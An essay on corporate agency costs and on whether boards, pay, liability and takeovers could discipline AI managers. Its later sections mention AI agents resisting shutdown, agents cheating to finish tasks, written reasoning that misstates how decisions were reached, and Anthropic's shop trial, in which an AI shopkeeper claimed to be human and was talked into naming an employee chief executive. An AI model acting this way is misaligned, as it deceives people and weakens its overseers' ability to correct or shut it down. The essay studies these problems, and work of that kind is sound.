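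Managers may also keep cash that shareholders would rather have. *Agency Conflicts and Cash* (Nikolov and Whited, 2014) used a model of investment and saving to work out which agency problems best explain how much cash companies hold. Perks mattered most, and pay that rises with the size of the company mattered less. In an earlier version that Nikolov presented, agency problems led companies to hold 22 per cent more cash and cost shareholders about 6 per cent. That version also included bonuses tied to current profits, so the 6 per cent may not apply to the published model, which left them out.

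The model's estimates of perks are based on companies' financial decisions, and a large pile of cash is an ambiguous sign of perks. Jarrad Harford and colleagues found in 2008 that companies with more entrenched managers held less cash than similar companies, and concluded that such managers would rather spend it. But companies hold more cash in countries where the law protects investors poorly.

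Fraud is harder still to measure, because successful fraud stays hidden. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated its extent from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists were looking too, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had seemed no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were equally honest, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much stayed hidden elsewhere.

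If investigators catch 1 company in 100 under normal conditions and 3 in 100 among Andersen's former clients, and the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud, then the normal chance of detection is one in three. The three economists' best estimate was almost exactly one in three, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. They estimated the total rate of misconduct by dividing the detected rate by the chance of detection. The table shows the share of large companies engaged in each kind of misconduct in an average year between 1998 and 2005.

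| Kind of misconduct | Detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | about 1% | 2.5% |
| Accounting cases pursued by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 2.6% | 8% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 10% |
| Misstated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 13.5% | 41% |

Dyck and his colleagues' main estimate was that 10 per cent of companies are committing fraud. Drawing on earlier research, they assumed that a fraud costs shareholders 25 per cent of the company's value if it comes to light and 11 per cent if it doesn't. The average loss is then about 16 per cent, so the annual cost across all companies is 1.6 per cent of the value of all shares. A loss of that size greatly reduces long-term savings. Over thirty years, $100 grows to $1,188 at 8.6 per cent a year, but to only $761 at 7 per cent.

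This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Extra scrutiny probably missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, which would make the true total higher. But a company loses the 25 per cent once, when the fraud comes to light, whereas the calculation counts it in every year that the fraud lasts. The cases are also allegations that companies settled out of court, and not all of them involve managers taking money from shareholders. In one, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that it had fixed prices with Christie's, but until then its customers had been paying for the scheme.

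The three estimates can't be added together. Taylor's 3 per cent and Nikolov's 6 per cent are one-off changes in value, while the fraud estimate is an annual loss. They may also overlap, since an entrenched executive may take more perks. The estimates suggest that delegation still cost shareholders several per cent of their companies' value decades after the correctives took hold, but none suggests that managers take most of what large companies earn.

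### Why the correction took so long

About fifty years passed between the publication of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* in 1932 and the takeover wave of the 1980s. Congress addressed self-dealing much sooner, passing the securities laws within two years of the book. Counting from 1932 is also somewhat misleading, because Cheffins shows that the separation of ownership and control became the norm in large companies only after the Second World War. Even so, managers who were merely complacent or too fond of growth had little to fear from shareholders for about thirty-five years.

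Jensen thought shareholders finally reacted because managers had wasted so much money in the 1970s. Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan offered a broader explanation in 2001. Deregulation and new information technology had opened a gap between what many companies earned and what they could have earned. Managers were slow to close it, partly because they had little financial incentive and partly because they didn't know how.

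Family firms seem to have responded in much the same way as companies with dispersed owners. They have fewer agency problems, so they should have adapted much faster if self-interested managers were the main obstacle. Many had also turned themselves into conglomerates in the 1960s. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found in 1996 that the takeovers of the 1980s, unlike those of the 1960s and 1970s, clustered in particular industries at particular times. Lazy managers are presumably spread across the economy, so the clusters point to changes in those industries.

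Bidders also needed money, and pension funds had grown large enough to supply it by investing in buyout funds and junk bonds. Pension funds also often sold bidders the large blocks of shares that made a takeover possible. The correction therefore depended on money that had been saved to pay pensions, not to discipline managers.

Holmström and Kaplan also considered that managers may not have misbehaved much. Stock markets are better than companies at moving money from declining industries to new ones. General Motors, for example, knew how to make cars, so its shareholders had little reason to want it to make computers. On this view, shareholders gained influence in the 1980s because the economy needed to move money between industries, and they could lose it again when less change is needed. The rapid growth of the 1960s fits this explanation better than the claim that American companies were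 badly run for decades.

But agency problems did contribute. In a sample of buyouts from the early 1980s, the chief executive's average stake rose from 1.4 to 6.4 per cent, and operating profits improved both in absolute terms and relative to the industry. An industry-wide change would not explain the relative improvement. However, buyout investors probably chose companies with unusual room to improve.

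Managers later adopted the view that companies should put shareholders first. The Business Roundtable, an association of about 200 chief executives, consistently opposed hostile takeovers until the mid-1990s. In 1997 it declared that the "paramount duty" of managers and boards was to shareholders. By then many of its members had share options and stood to gain from higher share prices. In August 2019 the association changed its position again and emphasised long-term benefits for workers, customers and other stakeholders.

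### Whom managers should serve

The Business Roundtable's reversals repeated a debate that began before Berle and Means published their book. In 1931 Berle argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers should use their powers only for the benefit of all the shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard law professor, replied the following year. He agreed that the law should stop managers from taking shareholders' profits, but he did not want it to encourage the view that companies exist only to make money for shareholders. Unemployment was rising, and Dodd pointed to executives at General Electric who accepted responsibilities to employees and the public as well as to shareholders.

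Berle replied, mainly on practical grounds, that lawyers could not give up the emphasis on shareholders until they had "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". A manager who owes a duty only to shareholders has to explain a fall in profits. If the manager may also serve workers, customers and the public, almost any decision helps one of them, so a judge will find it hard to identify a breach of duty.

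Berle and Dodd both wanted companies to serve the public, though people often remember Berle as the champion of shareholders and Dodd as the champion of the public. Berle thought shareholders might eventually rank equally with workers, customers and the community, or even below them, once the law could enforce those groups' claims. By 1954 he accepted that managers held their powers in trust for the whole community. Milton Friedman argued the opposite in 1970, saying that an executive is the shareholders' employee and should run the business as they wish.

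A Nevada law, Senate Bill 203, offers some evidence on Berle's practical objection. It weakened shareholder primacy, the principle that managers should put shareholders first. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2025) compares companies affected by the law with others, before and after the change. The affected companies lost value and made more acquisitions, but worse ones. They also spent less efficiently on equipment and research. Their environmental, social and governance scores fell, so there is no sign that managers used their new freedom to help anyone else.

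This supports Berle's view that weakening one duty without creating another mainly gives managers more freedom, but it doesn't show that enforceable duties to workers would fail in the same way. Nevada also attracts companies that want lenient rules, and their managers may be unusually likely to take advantage of such rules.

### Who paid for the gains

If managers had been too generous to workers, correcting this could enrich shareholders without making companies more productive. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some takeover gains came from breaking promises that workers could not enforce in court. Young employees, for example, may accept low wages because they expect the company to pay them more later.

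Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year for twenty years and expects to earn $50,000 a year in the first decade and $70,000 in the second. A bidder who buys the company after ten years can cut the wage to $60,000 and save $100,000 over the rest of the worker's career. With 10,000 such workers, the bidder saves $1 billion even though the company produces nothing more. The company may eventually produce less, because new employees will not accept low pay early on if they no longer trust its promise of higher pay later. Managers whom shareholders could not easily remove had been better able to keep such promises, so the separation of ownership and control had some value for workers.

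Holmström and Kaplan wrote that economists had come to accept efficiency as the main source of the gains from the decade's takeovers. They relied partly on the higher operating profits after buyouts. But profits also rise when wages fall, so this evidence cannot fully separate efficiency gains from wage cuts. Bertrand and Mullainathan's disputed results on the state takeover laws give some support to both explanations. Wages rose at protected companies, as Shleifer and Summers would expect, but productivity fell, which suggests that takeover pressure had done more than move money from workers to shareholders.

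Shareholders' gains after the takeover wave raise the same issue on a larger scale. The real value of American corporate equity per person grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 1989 to 2017, or roughly sevenfold overall. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40 per cent of this increase to a shift of income towards shareholders, mainly at the expense of workers' pay. It attributes another 25 per cent to economic growth, 21 per cent to investors' greater willingness to bear risk and 14 per cent to lower interest rates. The last two lead people to pay more for the same future profits.

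The estimate has changed with the data and the method. It was 54 per cent in an earlier version that covered only non-financial companies, and 44 per cent in a 2021 revision that covered the whole corporate sector. Shares in that sector had gained $34 trillion, so the revised estimate implied that about $15 trillion came from the shift in income. In all three versions, this shift accounts for more of the gain than economic growth does.

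The calculation does not identify what caused the shift. Managers who worked harder for shareholders may have held down wages, but weaker unions, foreign competition, automation and companies' greater power to set prices could have had the same effect. The calculation does show that rising share prices are a poor measure of the fall in agency costs. Less waste would let a company produce more from the same resources, but growth of every kind accounts for only a quarter of the increase. Shareholders could therefore have become much richer even if managers served them only slightly better.

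### Shares with extra votes

Some founders have meanwhile kept their shareholders from ever having the power that the takeover wave gave shareholders. They sell shares with one vote or none to the public and keep shares with several votes each. Google did this when it listed in 2004, giving its founders' shares ten votes each. Snap, which makes Snapchat, went further in 2017 and sold only shares with no votes to the public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares give him a majority of the votes, although other investors own most of the company.

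If a founder's shares carry *n* votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of the company has a majority when

*nx* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/(*n* + 1).

With ten votes a share, a founder needs just over 9.1 per cent of the company to outvote all the other shareholders, and with twenty votes, just under 4.8 per cent. At ten votes a share, the founder bears about 9 cents of every dollar that the company wastes. A salaried manager who owns 2 per cent bears even less, but the other shareholders can dismiss that manager.

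Berle and Means would have classified this as control through a legal device, along with pyramids and voting trusts. The arrangement can still serve investors. Shareholders sometimes misjudge an unfamiliar project, and a founder they can't dismiss is free to finish it. Investors know about the voting arrangement when they buy and can pay less if they expect the founder to abuse it, though the lower price compensates them only for the abuses they foresee.

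People who save through index funds have less chance to refuse to invest in companies with more than one class of shares. In 2017 the company that runs the S&P 500 stopped admitting such companies, but it dropped the rule in 2023. When one joins the index, the funds that track it have to buy its shares regardless of the founder's powers.

Some companies make the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years, much as New York once limited the life of voting trusts. Without such a limit, dissatisfied investors can sell their shares, but the buyers won't be able to replace the board either.

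## What the correctives require of a manager

The third premise of the argument from corporate history is that the correctives do not depend on managers being human. Economists' models support this premise, but the people who built the actual correctives could assume more about managers than the models do. Their managers wanted money, hoped for better jobs, feared prison and left when a board dismissed them. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes the decisions executives now make, may do none of these things.

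| Corrective | What it needs | With an AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive pay | A manager who wants money | Fails, unless designers build in that want |
| Reputation | A career that depends on present results | Weak for the system, stronger for its developer |
| Legal liability | Someone whom punishment hurts | Works only on the people around the system |
| Takeovers | A rival team with different faults | Weak if both teams use copies of one model |
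| Board supervision | Directors who understand the manager and can enforce a dismissal | Uncertain |
| Monitoring by staff | Employees who notice misconduct and report it | Shrinks as AI replaces employees |
| Debt | Lenders who can enforce payment | Still works |
| Product competition | Customers who can buy elsewhere | Still works |
| Audit | Reliable records and an honest auditor | Still works, perhaps with better records |
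| Shareholder votes | Enough votes to replace the board | Still works, if the new board can replace the manager |

### Money

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may each fail when the agent is an AI system. On incentives, he quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. Share options will not change the conduct of a system that has no use for money. Designers could make a system care about its own wealth, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

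Kolt is right about share options, but shareholders may not lose much without them. Boards use incentive pay largely to offset other things managers want, such as perks or an easier life, and a system that gets nothing from perks needs no bonus to forgo them. It could still pursue the wrong goal. Developers can use something like incentive pay against that, by rewarding a system during training for the results they want. But training rewards, like bonuses, can lead an agent to neglect whatever nobody measures. Even a system that didn't care about money might open unwanted customer accounts, as Wells Fargo's managers did, if it was trained to maximise the number of accounts.

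Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation. This objection will weaken as systems improve, because a more capable system makes fewer such mistakes but can do more harm if its goal is wrong. Human managers can be incompetent too, since Holmström and Kaplan thought that managers in the 1970s fell behind partly because they didn't know what to do.

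### Careers

Money also motivates managers through the jobs they hope to get later. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, considered the labour market the main discipline on managers and takeovers only the last resort. He compared a manager to the coach of a team, whose pay may not fall after a bad season but who will get worse offers in future. In his model, employers can't observe effort, so they set the manager's wage *w* each year from measured output *z* in earlier years:

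*w*ₜ = (1 − φ)(*z*ₜ₋₁ + φ*z*ₜ₋₂ + φ²*z*ₜ₋₃ + …).

φ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when luck affects output more. The weights add up to 1, so if interest rates are zero, the manager eventually loses a dollar of pay for every dollar of lost output. If φ is 0.5, a manager who neglects $100,000 worth of work loses $50,000 in pay the next year, $25,000 the year after, and so on. A manager with only one more year to work loses only the first $50,000, and Fama accepted that the discipline is weaker near retirement.

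Holmström examined Fama's claim in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) and found that it held only under restrictive conditions. If the manager values a dollar next year at only β dollars today, an extra dollar of output brings the manager future pay worth

β(1 − φ)/(1 − βφ).

With β at 0.9 and φ at 0.5, that is 82 cents. If results are noisier and φ is 0.9, it is 47 cents. The formula also assumes that the manager's ability keeps changing. If ability is fixed, employers learn more about it every year, so each new result matters less and the reason to work hard disappears. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected mathematical errors in the original paper but left its conclusions qualitatively the same.

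An AI manager resembles a manager whose ability is fixed, because a given version of a model is as able in its next job as in its last unless its developer updates it. If thousands of companies use copies of it, they will soon know its quality very precisely. One more good year would then do little to improve its prospects, even if it wanted a career.

The developer of an AI manager has a reputation to protect. Kolt cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputation and could train their systems to take it into account. A developer with thousands of corporate customers has more to lose from a scandal than any single executive. But concern for reputation restrains the developer only if customers can trace a failure to the model. The developer also has to please whoever chooses the supplier, and if that is the executives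 or directors, a system that makes them look good may sell better than one that serves shareholders.

### Punishment

A fine deters self-dealing only if the manager minds paying it. Kolt argues that AI agents do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Making a system value its freedom could also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

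He notes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's reply that companies raise a similar problem. Nobody can imprison a company, but the law influences companies through the people who own and run them, and it could reach AI managers the same way. If a controlling shareholder tells an AI manager to buy his property at an inflated price, a court can make him repay the money, just as it could if he had told a human executive to do it.

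Shareholders have a much weaker legal claim when an AI system harms them in a way that nobody intended or profited from. The obvious defendants would be the directors who trusted the system, and courts rarely hold directors liable for an honest mistake. Liability therefore remains useful against people who exploit an AI manager, but it does little when the manager drifts from shareholders' interests on its own.

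### Rival teams

A takeover corrects bad management only if the new managers do not repeat the old ones' mistakes. Suppose one management team in ten has a particular serious fault. If a bidder replaces a faulty team with an unrelated one, the new team has a 10 per cent chance of having the same fault. If both teams rely on copies of the same AI model, and the fault lies in the model, the new team is certain to have it. If half of potential bidders use that model, the average chance is 55 per cent. Bidders might also fail to notice the problem, because an analyst who uses the same model may consider the company well run.

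New owners can give the same model different instructions, which would be enough if the old instructions were the problem. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, found limits to what instructions can change. Park presented four models with 20 business decisions, each with two options, and tested whether changing the circumstances would reverse their recommendations. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which developers steer a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The training made the model much less likely to change its recommendation, even when there were legitimate reasons to. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid. Park concludes that a company that buys such a system also acquires some of the vendor's priorities, and cannot remove them by writing better instructions.

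Some of this rigidity is desirable, since few owners would want a system that agreed to endanger workers whenever profits fell. Park could not compare the commercial models before and after training, so the evidence about the cause is indirect. But the experiments suggest that two companies with the same vendor may share faults that neither can correct.

Human managers also make the same mistakes as one another, as the conglomerates of the 1960s showed. Takeovers would therefore become less effective only gradually as companies came to rely on fewer models. A bidder who suspected the model could still choose another vendor or a human team.

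### What needs no human at the top

Jensen's argument for debt applies equally to an AI manager, because debt takes cash away from whoever runs the company. Unpaid lenders can go to court whether or not the manager fears bankruptcy.

Product competition does not require a human manager either. A company that wastes money has to charge more or earn less than its rivals, and may eventually fail. Auditors can check an AI manager's accounts as they check anyone else's, and the system can keep much more detailed records than an executive would. Shareholders' votes also count whether the manager is a human or an AI. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove directors without giving a reason, although they usually need one if the board is staggered.

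These correctives still depend on people other than the manager. Lenders need judges to enforce their claims, and auditors need a reason to be honest. Fama thought that auditors' reputations would supply one, so auditing still depends on career concerns, though they are the auditor's rather than the manager's.

Most of these correctives also protect shareholders' money rather than their power. Debt limits how much cash an AI manager can waste, but not what it does with the rest. Competition rewards profitable companies, including any that profit by deceiving their customers, as in Christiano's scenario. It would also favour a very profitable AI manager that the owners could not in practice dismiss. Only votes directly affect whether the owners remain in charge, and they work only if the board that shareholders elect can control the manager.

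### Understanding and dismissing an AI manager

A board can't judge a manager whose decisions it does not understand. Kolt expects highly capable AI agents to be expensive to monitor, especially if they work faster and on a larger scale than people can, and he notes that many business decisions are hard to evaluate anyway. He quotes three law professors who point out that it is circular to ask people to monitor systems meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they might have the same faults, and a company that trusted them would rely on its AI manager even more.

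Directors already supervise executives who know more than they do, partly by comparing the company with its rivals. In some ways an AI manager would be easier to examine than a human one. Kolt points out that developers can log everything an AI agent does, read the intermediate reasoning it writes down, and run experiments on it that would be impossible with a person. For example, an AI could be tested in a thousand simulated crises before its appointment, which a board cannot do with a candidate for chief executive.

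An AI manager's records are useful only if they are accurate and the directors can follow them. Kolt cites research showing that a system's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the reasoning can be too long for anyone to read. Boards that can't interpret the records may do more harm than good by intervening, like the poorly informed outside directors that Duchin and his colleagues studied.

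Friendship with directors gives human managers an advantage over boards that an AI manager may lack. Chekroun describes how the board of Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, approved a $300 million purchase of a struggling music streaming company owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. A court dismissed the shareholders' suit, although it called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Chekroun argues that directors naturally defer to people they know, and Taylor attributed part of boards' reluctance to dismiss chief executives to the same cause. Directors might find it much less awkward to replace an AI manager.

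Kolt warns that switching off an AI agent could be too disruptive when a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist. The first problem seems likely to arise sooner, since a company can come to depend on a system that doesn't try to protect itself.

Dismissal removes a bad manager, and the threat of it deters others from behaving badly. If an AI manager has no fear of losing its position, dismissal can only work by removing it, so the board has to notice drift and act on it every time. Boards have been slow to do this even with human managers, whom the fear of dismissal already restrained somewhat.

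### The staff below

Employees also monitor their managers, although lists of correctives rarely mention this. Fama thought economists had paid too little attention to monitoring "from bottom to top". Junior managers can gain by overtaking a lazy or incompetent superior. They also have a reason to care how well the company performs, because other employers will judge everyone who worked there by it.

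The best evidence on what employees contribute comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, and read roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. About 30 per cent of the cases came to light through the company's own governance, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis, which left 152 cases.

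Employees exposed 17 per cent of these cases, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed about 15 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors about 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7 per cent and shareholders only 3 per cent. Banks and other lenders exposed none. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some journalists and regulators may have acted on secret tips from employees.

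Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by access to information and by rewards. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to search for it. People who report fraud against the American government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers, and those in the sample who succeeded received $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

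Most whistleblowers had much less to gain. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Auditors had little incentive to expose fraud either. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. This counts against Fama's theory that reputation keeps auditors honest. New rules worked better, and after 2002 the auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent.

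The sample contains only frauds that became public, so it can't show how many a board or an auditor prevented. The companies also settled most of the cases without admitting anything. Still, the sample shows that shareholders learn about many frauds from people they neither appointed nor paid to look.

An AI manager would not at first remove these people. It might even be less able to intimidate them than a human boss, if it had no personal hold over them. But as AI systems take over the work of accountants, salespeople and junior managers, fewer employees will be placed to notice fraud. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that looking after the remaining employees could be "mission-critical" to keeping AI on track. A board that cuts staff to save money may not realise it is also losing informants, because their monitoring never appeared as a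 cost.

Employees can also defeat a corrective. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), more than 700 employees revolted and Microsoft threatened to hire them. Altman got his job back, and the company restructured its board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him and no financial stake that might have made them hesitate. But if the employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company that could do very little.

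OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit and answered to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders, so Altman's dismissal and return is not an example of owners failing to remove a manager. It also doesn't establish whether the board was right to dismiss him. If the dismissal was a mistake, the employees corrected it. Either way, the board's power to dismiss Altman depended on whether other people would keep working without him.

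AI systems that replaced those employees might not threaten to resign, which would remove this obstacle. But if one AI system managed a company and also did most of its work, switching it off could stop the company, just as 700 resignations could. The board could then dismiss the manager only if it had something else ready to do the work.

### Human directors and real authority

Most jurisdictions already require company directors to be natural persons, according to *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), which also reports that directors can't delegate their fiduciary duties to an AI system. *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* notes that Delaware, California and Nevada all have this requirement. One exception is Kazakhstan, which in 2025 gave an AI system a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund.

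The Delaware Code requires directors to be natural persons, but it allows others to manage a company under the board's direction, and its section on officers, such as the chief executive, does not repeat the requirement. A court might still refuse to accept an AI system as chief executive, but a human could hold the title and approve whatever the system recommended.

The directors could do much the same. The law fully protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It refers to experts as persons, so it is unclear whether advice directly from an AI system would qualify. The directors would have a stronger claim to protection if an officer passed on the same advice in a report.

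*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can keep the right to decide (formal authority) while losing effective control over decisions (real authority). A board can reject any proposal, but if it knows little about the alternatives, it does better to approve a reasonable one, because rejecting it may lead to something worse. The manager then has real authority without formal authority. The paper shows that this happens more often when the people in charge have too many decisions to make or too little time.

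In their model, the board learns enough to choose for itself with probability *E*, and the manager learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. The manager therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the best project for shareholders would earn *B*, and the manager's favourite earns a fraction α of that on average, the expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

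before counting the cost of the board's own research.

Suppose that *B* is $100 million and α is 0.8. If a human manager is well informed 90 per cent of the time and the board 10 per cent of the time, the manager determines 81 per cent of decisions and the expected profit is about $75 million. Now suppose that an AI manager is well informed 99 per cent of the time, and that the directors are well informed only 2 per cent of the time because its proposals are harder to check. The AI manager determines 97 per cent of decisions, and the expected profit rises to about $80 million. The directors have good reason to be pleased with the results, even though the share of decisions they determine has fallen from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

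If the AI manager's preferences later drift and α falls to 0.5, expected profit drops to about $50 million. The directors can still reject any proposal, but they rarely know which ones to reject. In the model they know α, so they would realise they should study more proposals themselves. Real directors would have to infer the drift from the company's results, which also depend on luck.

Park applies this distinction to AI systems that only give advice. A system that chooses which options to present, and how to describe the trade-offs between them, can acquire real authority even if managers sign every decision. Executives may be willing to let this happen. Bana and Julka cite a study by SAP in which about 74 per cent of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends. SAP sells business software, so it has an interest in that finding, and executives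 who trust advice may still question it.

Directors could also use AI to recover some of their authority. Bana and Julka point out that boards have always depended on managers for information, and AI tools now let directors analyse market data and old board papers themselves. If such tools made the directors in the example well informed half the time, the AI manager would determine only about half of the decisions, and the expected profit would return to about $75 million even after the drift. The tools must not share the manager's faults, however, which is hard to guarantee if both come from the same vendor.

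## Whether the correctives can be rebuilt for AI managers

Share options and fines do not influence a manager that has no use for money. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that capable AI agents will have a use for it, because pursuing any goal takes resources such as money, energy and above all computing power. A court that can take these away can therefore influence what an agent does. If they are right, several correctives that seemed to need a human manager could work again. Owners would also have methods that they never had with people, such as testing thousands of copies of a manager before appointing it.

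### Companies owned by people and run by AI

A court must find the AI agent that broke the law before it can fine it, since fining a different agent would deter nobody. But an agent may make many copies of itself for one job and hire other developers' systems to help, and all of them may be gone by the time anyone discovers that one broke into a private network.

Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People named in a public register would own it, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and banks and suppliers would check each transaction against the register, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. The manager could give its subordinates limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100, and revoke them later.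 The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the company's own act, so the company couldn't argue that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions.

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents. The bill would make such a company pay for the harm its agents cause and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and his colleagues welcome the idea but object that the bill includes no register, keys or disclosure of owners, so victims may not know which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and his colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least give the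 law some control over them.

The proposal works well for agents that would otherwise act anonymously. It matters less for an AI manager at a large listed company, because everyone already knows which company to sue. Its usefulness in that case depends on whether taking the company's assets would change the manager's conduct.

### Whether a fine would work

Arbel and colleagues define an agent as something that behaves in ways that tend to bring about a particular result, and tries another way when one is blocked. If a fine would make the result harder to reach, a competent agent will avoid the fine, whether or not it can fear the fine or feel its loss. They deny that this treats AI agents as people. They have put a simulation online in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models adjust.

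This largely meets Kolt's objection about money, since a system can value money purely as a means. But the strength of the incentive depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose that misconduct advances the manager's goal by *g*, that a court catches it with probability *p* and takes *F* dollars, and that each dollar would later have advanced the goal by *v*. The fine deters the manager if

*pFv* > *g*.

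A manager building up a business over twenty years may have a large *v*, but *v* is close to zero for an agent whose only goal is to finish a task tonight, because nothing it loses tomorrow affects the task. Fama's manager who is about to retire has the same weak incentive. Much of the misconduct that researchers have measured in AI agents is of this kind, where the agent cheats to complete its current task.

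Limited liability also caps *F* at what the company owns. Suppose an AI manages a company with $1 million of assets, and the company could gain $300,000 by doing something that would cost strangers $10 million. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the expected damages are $2 million, which would be enough to deter the AI if the company could pay in full. But the company can lose only what it has, so going ahead would leave it with an average of 80 per cent of $1.3 million, or $1.04 million, which is more than it has now. Arbel and his colleagues note that courts can already make owners pay if they have given a company too little capital, and that legislators could remove limited liability altogether, but both remedies again rely on deterring people.

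A more basic difficulty for shareholders is that the fine comes out of their own investment. This may be reasonable when their company has harmed an outsider. But if the AI manager has spent the shareholders' money on its own goals, fining the company only adds to their loss. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the goals of these companies will "generally match those of high-level agentic managers", which is close to what Berle and Means complained about. The proposal therefore protects outsiders from the company more than it protects shareholders from the manager.

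Owners would keep one strong remedy, which a footnote in the article describes. An owner who dislikes how the AI agents use the company's assets can withdraw all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. But a manager that may lose everything even if it behaves well has less reason to behave well. The owner can restore that incentive by letting the AI agents use some of the assets for their own goals, but this is an agency rent, and such rents can compound.

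### Policing subordinates

Under the proposal, an AI manager would have good reason to watch the agents below it. An agent with broad powers and different goals could spend the company's money or commit a crime for which the company would pay. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key, so it might at first let the other only compare taxi prices, and extend its powers as trust grew. They compare this to founders choosing partners who share their aims, but safely hiring stock clerks who do not.

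A supervisor may want to do the job well but be unable to, as the AI company Anthropic found when it let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first trial, in 2025, the AI shopkeeper lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second trial, in which the company used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and appointed another AI agent, "Seymour Cash", as its chief executive. The shopkeeper needed the chief executive's approval for financial decisions, which is roughly the separation of proposal from approval that Fama and Jensen recommended.

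Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. The generosity had shifted to refunds and credits, which the chief executive was not trying to limit. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

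The shop did start to make money, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It thinks the chief executive may have been a hindrance, because the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

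The trial tested the proposal only partly, because neither agent stood to lose its computing power if the shop failed, and much stronger models are now available. But it was a more demanding test of management than the AI system's seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, where the other directors can outvote it. The shopkeeper chose products and set prices every day, though people stocked the shelves and had to approve its purchases.

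One episode in the trial casts doubt on the idea that AI managers would guard their keys. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one proposal. The shopkeeper then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the trial had to step in. A digital certificate would stop an impostor who has no key, but it would not help if the agent holding the key could be talked into handing it over.

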